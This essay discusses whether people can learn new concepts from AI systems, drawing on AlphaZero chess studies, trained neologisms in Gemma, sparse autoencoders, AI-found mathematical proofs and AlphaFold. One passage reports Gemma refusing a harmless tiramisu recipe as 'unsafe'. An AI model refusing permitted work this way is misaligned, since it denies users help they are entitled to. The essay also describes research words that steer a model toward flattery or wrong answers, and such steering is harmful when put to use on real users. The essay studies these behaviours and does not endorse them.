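We can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers discarded nearly all the vectors before any person saw them, largely because the student network had already learned them or did not learn them well enough. The concepts hardest to teach are probably among those discarded, or among those that no simple weighted sum can represent. What a network can learn from examples may also differ from what a person can.

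The concepts that players did learn were mostly new uses of old ideas. The players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining the two in these positions. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from machines, but it is weak evidence that people can learn a concept as foreign to them as oxygen was to a chemist in 1775.

Go players seem to have learned from machines outside the laboratory as well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which people played better after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. But a player can copy the moves a program often plays without knowing what they are for.

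### Why give machine concepts new names?

The grandmasters learned from examples, and even the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. The researchers admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles on provoking weaknesses have in common for AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the chess study, argue that people will need new words for such concepts.

A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Words also combine to form new ones, so someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse". A paragraph describing a house would be hard to combine in this way.

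One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but reply that it would be too cumbersome. Convenience is a good reason to invent words, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. They also point out that a word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't make them understand it. The word "oxygen" came from a mistaken theory of acids, but it became useful because chemists could collect the gas and experiment with it.

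### Training a new word into a model

A language model stores each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a new word, w, Hewitt and colleagues add one more list and leave every other number in the model alone. They write prompts that contain the word, and pair each prompt x with a response that shows the intended concept, y₁, and one that doesn't, y₂. Gradient descent then looks for the embedding E_w that minimises the average of a penalty,

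L(x, y₁, y₂),

which is lower when the model favours y₁ over y₂. The word comes to mean whatever makes the model produce the preferred responses. A user who never types the word gets exactly the original model.

One of their words was for obeying a length limit. When they asked Gemma, a small Google model, to ensure that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, it never did so on their test questions. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word, many more responses had the right length.

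Another new word stood for variety. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting a given number within ten tries, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. Its guesses were much more varied when the prompt used the new word.

Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine. Hewitt and colleagues tried the reverse, with a word for what Gemma itself counts as a good response. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused when asked for one that was extremely not good, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers 3.8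 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" answers 3.2.

So the researchers learned from the word that Gemma rates rich language high and refusals low. People have concepts for both, and could have found this preference by reading the scores.

### Can a model define its new words?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that a model can often describe a new word in plain English without being trained on a definition. They trained words for seven simple concepts into a newer version of Gemma, then asked it a dozen questions about each word. A stronger model condensed the replies into a description. They tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether Gemma behaved the same way.

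The table shows how far the word, the description and the best one-word synonym moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. A score of 100 means Gemma matched the examples, and a higher score means it went further than they did.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
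| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Most of the descriptions do well on this test, but it measures whether a model can follow a description, not whether a person would understand the word from it. For example, the description of "wrong answers" is an instruction to reply with a random word, a string of characters or broken sentences. A model that follows it produces plenty of wrong answers, but the description doesn't mention making false statements, so a reader would get a poor idea of what a wrong answer is.

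The clearest example is the word "lack", which Gemma offered as a synonym for the new word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. These models treat it as a request to be brief, which no English speaker would guess. A definition made entirely of familiar words can therefore still mislead readers, much as "mass" and "species" can.

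People chose all seven concepts and already had words for them. A harder test used a new word for responses that are more probable under a stronger Gemini model than a reference response is, a concept people don't use in everyday life. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. So a new word can pass a concept from one machine to another. The word helps people control the model but does little for their understanding, because they can use it without knowing what the responses have in common.

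### Do sparse autoencoders find concepts people lack?

Nobody chooses which features a sparse autoencoder will find in a network's activity, so some of those features could in principle be concepts that people don't have.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are useful mainly for discovery, where researchers start with an open question such as what makes people click on a headline. When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods tend to do better. In one comparison on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did not beat classifiers built directly on the network's activity.

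Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that by an "unknown" concept they mean one that the researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer. The concept may be an ordinary one whose connection to the outcome is new. For example, someone who already knows what surprise is might learn that it predicts clicks.

The usual way of labelling features also favours familiar concepts. A language model reads texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that don't, and proposes a description of the difference. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. A feature that responded to something with no name would get a poor description and a low score, and would look like noise.

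Tests on images have so far looked only for things that people already know. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on a vision model's activity without labels. It had a feature that matched reasonably well for about 26% of the categories in a standard set of labelled scenes, compared with 8% for an older statistical method. On photographs of butterflies that mimic one another, the features that best separated two subspecies corresponded to marks that experts already use. The researchers chose known traits because they would have no established answer against which to check a real discovery, and they leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

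More candidates come from biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models, each trained on gene activity in more than 30 million cells. For every feature, Kendiukhov compared the 20 most associated genes with five databases of known biology. In one model, 52% of the features matched something in the databases, such as cell division or DNA repair, and in the other 31% did.

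The rest might include undescribed biology, but they might also reflect gaps in the databases or quirks in how laboratories measured the cells. Kendiukhov labels nearly all the features "novel", meaning only that a simpler mathematical method had missed them. The models also seem to have learned which genes are active together, but not which ones control the others. When Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that suppressed individual genes, only 3 of 48 gene regulators produced a response specific to the genes they control.

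The best example of new knowledge comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. It examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and concluded that the lengths of the fragments were a useful sign of the disease. A simple model that used only the lengths then got a ranking score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. This was a pilot, but it shows how people can check such a finding, because anyone with the blood samples can measure the fragments without the original model. The finding also fits the pattern that Peng and colleagues describe, because biologists already had the concept of fragment length and learned only its connection with Alzheimer's.

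None of this work has yet produced a clear case of people learning a new concept from an autoencoder. The tests may be more responsible for this than the networks, since researchers mostly count a feature as a success when they recognise it. For many purposes, it is enough to find a familiar concept that nobody had thought to use, which a developer could then add to the list in a concept bottleneck model.

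### What counts as learning a concept?

If concepts sort cases and support predictions, a person who has learned one should be able to do both with new cases. The grandmasters partly did this when they predicted AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions. But every position in the final test was an example of a concept they had just studied, so they never had to decide whether the concept applied. A harder test would mix in positions that look similar but call for an ordinary move. Someone who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would get those wrong.

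Being able to define a concept is neither necessary nor enough for understanding it. A grandmaster may recognise the right moment for a move without being able to describe it, while a person could recite the definition of Gemma's new word for wrong answers and misunderstand it. A better test of a definition is whether it helps with cases it wasn't written for. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carry over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly, because they often described what was on the board instead of a reusable idea. A method that looks for properties present after one move but not after the alternative nearly tripled their average score. It also worked for Go, draughts and shogi. The score rates only the explanations, so people would still have to show that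 they can use them.

Checking an AI system takes more understanding than imitating it. A player who trains until their moves always match AlphaZero's will also copy its mistakes. The human simulator learns to give the answers people would give, and this player has likewise learned to give the machine's answers, right or wrong. To catch a mistake, the player has to know why an idea works. In the puzzle with the bishop, the queen sacrifice works only after Black's pawn has advanced, and a player who understands this will reject the sacrifice if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster's comments suggest this kind of understanding, since they explain how White can use the advanced pawn to open lines against the king.

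Such understanding may be out of reach for most people who have to rely on AI. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions because they suspected that only players at the edge of human knowledge could go beyond it, and even these players found some of the positions very complicated. Hewitt and colleagues expect a new word to succeed only if its concept is close to what people already understand. People might have to learn a series of intermediate concepts before they could understand a more distant one, as a student would have to learn Newton's mechanics before relativity.

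The same standard would apply to a doctor who claimed to have learned how a network tells men's eyes from women's. We could ask the doctor to sort new photographs without the network's help, and then to pick out the ones the network is likely to get wrong.

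## Can science use AI results before people understand them?

Even the chess champions who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned only some of them. If scientists had to restate every AI result in their own concepts before using it, they would leave many results unused for years and might never use others.

Scientists can use an AI result before anyone understands it if they have another good reason to trust it. A mathematician can rely on a theorem because a computer has checked every step of the proof, and a biologist can rely on a model because its earlier predictions came true. An explanation would still help them in ways that a proof check or a good record can't. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where AI systems settled many famous problems in 2026 with arguments that hardly anyone understood at first.

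### What a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step. Human authors skip steps that readers can fill in, but a proof assistant such as Lean requires every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude formalized that theorem in Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems in the process.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which in turn determines how evenly prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct after checking four things:

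- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

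Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to add a convenient axiom.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every "good" number is even, but a mistake in the definition means that no number counts as good. Lean will accept a very short proof, and the theorem will be worthless. People therefore have to understand the claim, but not the argument for it. Checking a proof by computer amounts to a concept constraint on the claim alone. The 17 million lines supporting it can use any concepts that Lean can define.

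Mathematicians can use the theorem straight away. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than √x·ln x/(8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. That bound no longer depends on an unproved assumption. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, too many to count, but the formula's error is less than 4 × 10²⁰, so it gets roughly the first 17 digits right.

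People could wait a long time for an explanation. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the written version of the proof is 60,000 pages long. Someone who mastered ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to get through it. Alpöge gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke.

Unchecked proofs are less reliable. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, only some of which had Lean proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of sign errors and repaired 14 others, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026).

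### What the check leaves out

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maksym Radziwill of New York University made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, arguing that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the Lean code doesn't answer.

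De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share and understand a proof. A proof is supposed to let a mathematician see that a theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it, but everyone who now accepts the Riemann hypothesis is trusting other people and their programs.

De Toffoli and Duede are right about the kind of reason people have for accepting a proof they don't understand, but it is still a very good reason. They acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on results from outside their own fields. Several independent checkers are also less likely to miss a gap than a tired referee. Their argument is stronger when it describes what people still lack. Someone who understands a proof can often adapt it to another problem or see which of the theorem's assumptions is unnecessary.

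*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the work on a proof into stages. After a proof has been generated and verified, someone has to write it up clearly, other mathematicians have to digest and accept it, and the field has to work it into its standard theory. At that last stage the result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. AI mainly speeds up the first two, so results accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Tao points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had already digested, which suggests that neglecting the later stages could eventually hold back AI too.

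Better writing by AI won't necessarily solve the problem. In human papers, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where to slow down. Tao worries that a highly polished AI proof could lack these signs and be easy to read but hard to learn from.

Alpöge's announcement gave mathematicians a proof that they could rely on but not follow. On the same day, the president of the American Mathematical Society released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which aims to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis without any AI. Another mathematician had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. Mathematicians could follow the manuscript, but many number theorists were withholding judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

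### New concepts or new combinations?

How quickly people can restate an AI proof may depend on whether it introduces new concepts or combines old ones. The 3SUM problem is a good example of combination. The task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and theorists had built a large body of work on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method that Claude had discovered, with an exponent of 1.9992. This refutes the hypothesis, though even for a trillion numbers the method saves only about 2% of the steps, before counting any overheads.

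The method modifies techniques for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) that Schönhage and Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the model's proof, which re-derived published results instead of citing them and used more algebra than necessary. The original method relied on random choices. They removed that requirement and also solved a potentially harder problem.

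Vassilevska Williams had suggested the same approach to students years earlier, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, had written up some unsuccessful attempts by 2023. To see how close they had been, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available models Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper, and a paper containing some related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour, then found a fast enough method for 3SUM in another 30 to 45 minutes. Without the notes, neither model could refute the conjectures in three tries.

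This is good evidence that people already had the main idea. But by then Vassilevska Williams knew which of Coppersmith's papers to attach, and finding it among decades of literature may have been a large part of the discovery.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient program can find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give, unless some famously hard problems turn out to be easy. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's the night it was released. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, Moshkovitz says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and calls the code "alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few spot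 checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help, and had to ask another OpenAI model to piece together the code's basic properties from claims scattered through the text.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026) identifies the construction of the random noise used in the proof as new. The proof uses this noise in a noise test, which changes a question slightly at random and checks whether the answer stays the same. The noise must rarely disturb honest answers but limit dishonest ones, so that any answers that pass consist mostly of simple patterns. An existing theorem about simple patterns then applies unchanged. Researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but could not fit them into a complete proof.

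The code is therefore a new concept whose purpose people can describe. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who rushed out a related result in September after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Their result was weaker than OpenAI's, but they too had invented a new code to reach it.

Mathematics has an advantage over chemistry here. Any new concept in a Lean proof must be defined using concepts already in Lean, so it can always be translated into familiar terms, even if the translation is too long to be useful. Priestley had no such definition of oxygen, and neural networks don't come with definitions of the patterns they use.

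AI proofs can look unfamiliar even when the available concepts are more than two thousand years old. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* using only Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in a standard English translation of Euclid. The models tended to argue from first principles instead of citing the most advanced result available, much as Claude did in the 3SUM proof.

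Part of this difference comes from convention, since Euclid often uses a definition without saying so. In three runs of one model, 68% of the proofs followed Euclid's reasoning but cited it in more or less detail than he did, and 27% proved the proposition a different way. This was more common for propositions with long proofs. The comparison includes only one human text, so it can't show how much two human mathematicians would differ.

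Before the Riemann proof, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Nobody yet knows whether the 17 million lines contain a new branch.

### How soon people caught up

People understood some of the results within days. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a proposed simple test for whether one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Others had verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites Tao's 21 July "digestion" of the counterexample.

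In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, yet people improved on it substantially within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes a counterexample to a different problem, for which people did almost all the work but were inspired by the AI's disproof.

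Six weeks after the 3SUM result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, published a different method that avoids the machinery Claude had used. It also extends to deciding whether a list contains five numbers that add up to zero, or seven, or any other odd number. For thirty years, theorists had used the 3SUM hypothesis to argue that many problems in geometry take quadratic time. The 3SUM result undermined those arguments, but *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026), by other theorists, shows that many of them still work under a different hypothesis, with almost the same proofs.

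Aaronson wrote the day after OpenAI's October release that people had understood almost none of its 372 results. Eight days after the Riemann proof appeared, there was still no paper explaining it. Length and presentation seem to have affected how quickly people understood results at least as much as novelty did. People built on the unit distance result quickly even though it used unexpected ideas, while a very long proof can be hard to follow even if every idea in it is familiar. These are only a few cases, though, and specialists have had very little time to study the hardest ones.

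### When a good record is enough

Empirical scientists rely on a record of successful predictions, because no program can certify their results as Lean certifies a proof. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories scientists have traditionally preferred. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers and their partners have made predicted shapes available for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had measured only about 200,000 in half a century, so requiring biologists to understand each prediction before using it would have deprived them of a great many protein shapes.

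AlphaFold 2 earned much of its reputation in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Users can estimate a method's error rate from a record like this. If a method is wrong with probability p, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, that is about 5%. So after 300 straight successes, a user can be fairly confident that the method errs less than 1% of the time.

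The calculation is reliable only if new cases resemble the old ones. AlphaFold 2 has no input for temperature, so it predicts the same shape for an egg-white protein whether the egg is raw or boiled, although boiling unfolds the protein. Someone who knows that weak bonds hold the protein in shape will expect heat to break them, and will suspect that strong acid might do the same. Without that knowledge, a person relying on the model's record would have to test each condition separately. The caloric theory also had an excellent record, and nobody could have told from that record that the theory would fail for efficient engines.

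The explanation doesn't have to describe how AlphaFold 2 reaches its answers. Biologists understand a good deal about what holds proteins together, and can use this to judge when to trust a prediction they couldn't have made themselves. They can also test the predictions, because the output is a set of positions for atoms. As with the Riemann proof, people understand the claim but not its derivation.

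Testing takes time, however. If AI systems propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, a queue of untested hypotheses will build up. Requiring an explanation for every result would create a second queue, but a good explanation can shorten the first by showing which hypotheses aren't worth testing.

### Could science become illegible?

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) worries that AI systems will express their discoveries in concepts that don't match ours, especially once they form research communities and write mainly for each other. Discoveries might then accumulate unused because no laboratory, clinic or regulator could interpret them. Carter wants new archives for AI findings and systems that specialise in explaining them to people, but doesn't want to slow AI research down.

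One reply is that people have long used things they don't understand. Carter's example is metformin, which millions of people have taken for diabetes over some 70 years, though scientists still don't fully know how it works. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments. But doctors are justified in prescribing it because researchers could give it to patients and measure their blood sugar. Researchers could test an AI-designed drug in the same way, even if nobody knew why the AI chose that design.

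The reply doesn't cover claims that are themselves stated in unfamiliar terms. If an AI recommended a drug because it improved a property of the body that people could neither name nor measure, no ordinary trial could show whether it worked. Researchers could look for health effects they recognise, but they might miss the benefit or harm the AI had identified.

McAllister (2026), in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, helps to show when people can work with a new ontology. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. Ampère explained this by forces between currents and Faraday by fields, and physicists did not fit the effect fully into a general theory until the 1880s. Throughout these changes, anyone with a wire and a compass could produce the effect. Inventors were using it in telegraphs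 by the late 1830s, so in this case people used the effect before they fully understood it.

McAllister argues that science can completely replace its ontology as long as people can identify the phenomenon without relying on the theory. Doctors, for example, could still recognise broadly the same diseases after they stopped blaming bad air and started blaming microorganisms.

McAllister thinks the human sciences can't use AI results before people understand them. Washing someone is a purification rite only because of what it means to the people involved, and a description that mentioned only bodies and water would leave out the rite. By the same reasoning, if an AI's theory of marriage left out what people understand by marrying, it would be hard to say the theory was about marriage. By contrast, people could test an AI's theory of magnetism with a compass, however strange its concepts were.

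The boundary isn't always clear. Biology is a natural science, but biologists can't count the species on an island until they choose a species concept. It may be safer to ask, for each claim, whether people who haven't adopted the AI's theory can identify what the claim is about and tell whether it came true.

Past cases in which people used a result before understanding it may also make the future look easier than it will be. Physicists had sixty years to explain Ørsted's needle, and they remember it partly because they succeeded. After the 3SUM result, specialists dropped other work to study a single algorithm. They can't do that for every result in a release of several hundred, so many correct and useful results may remain unexplained because nobody has chosen to work on them.
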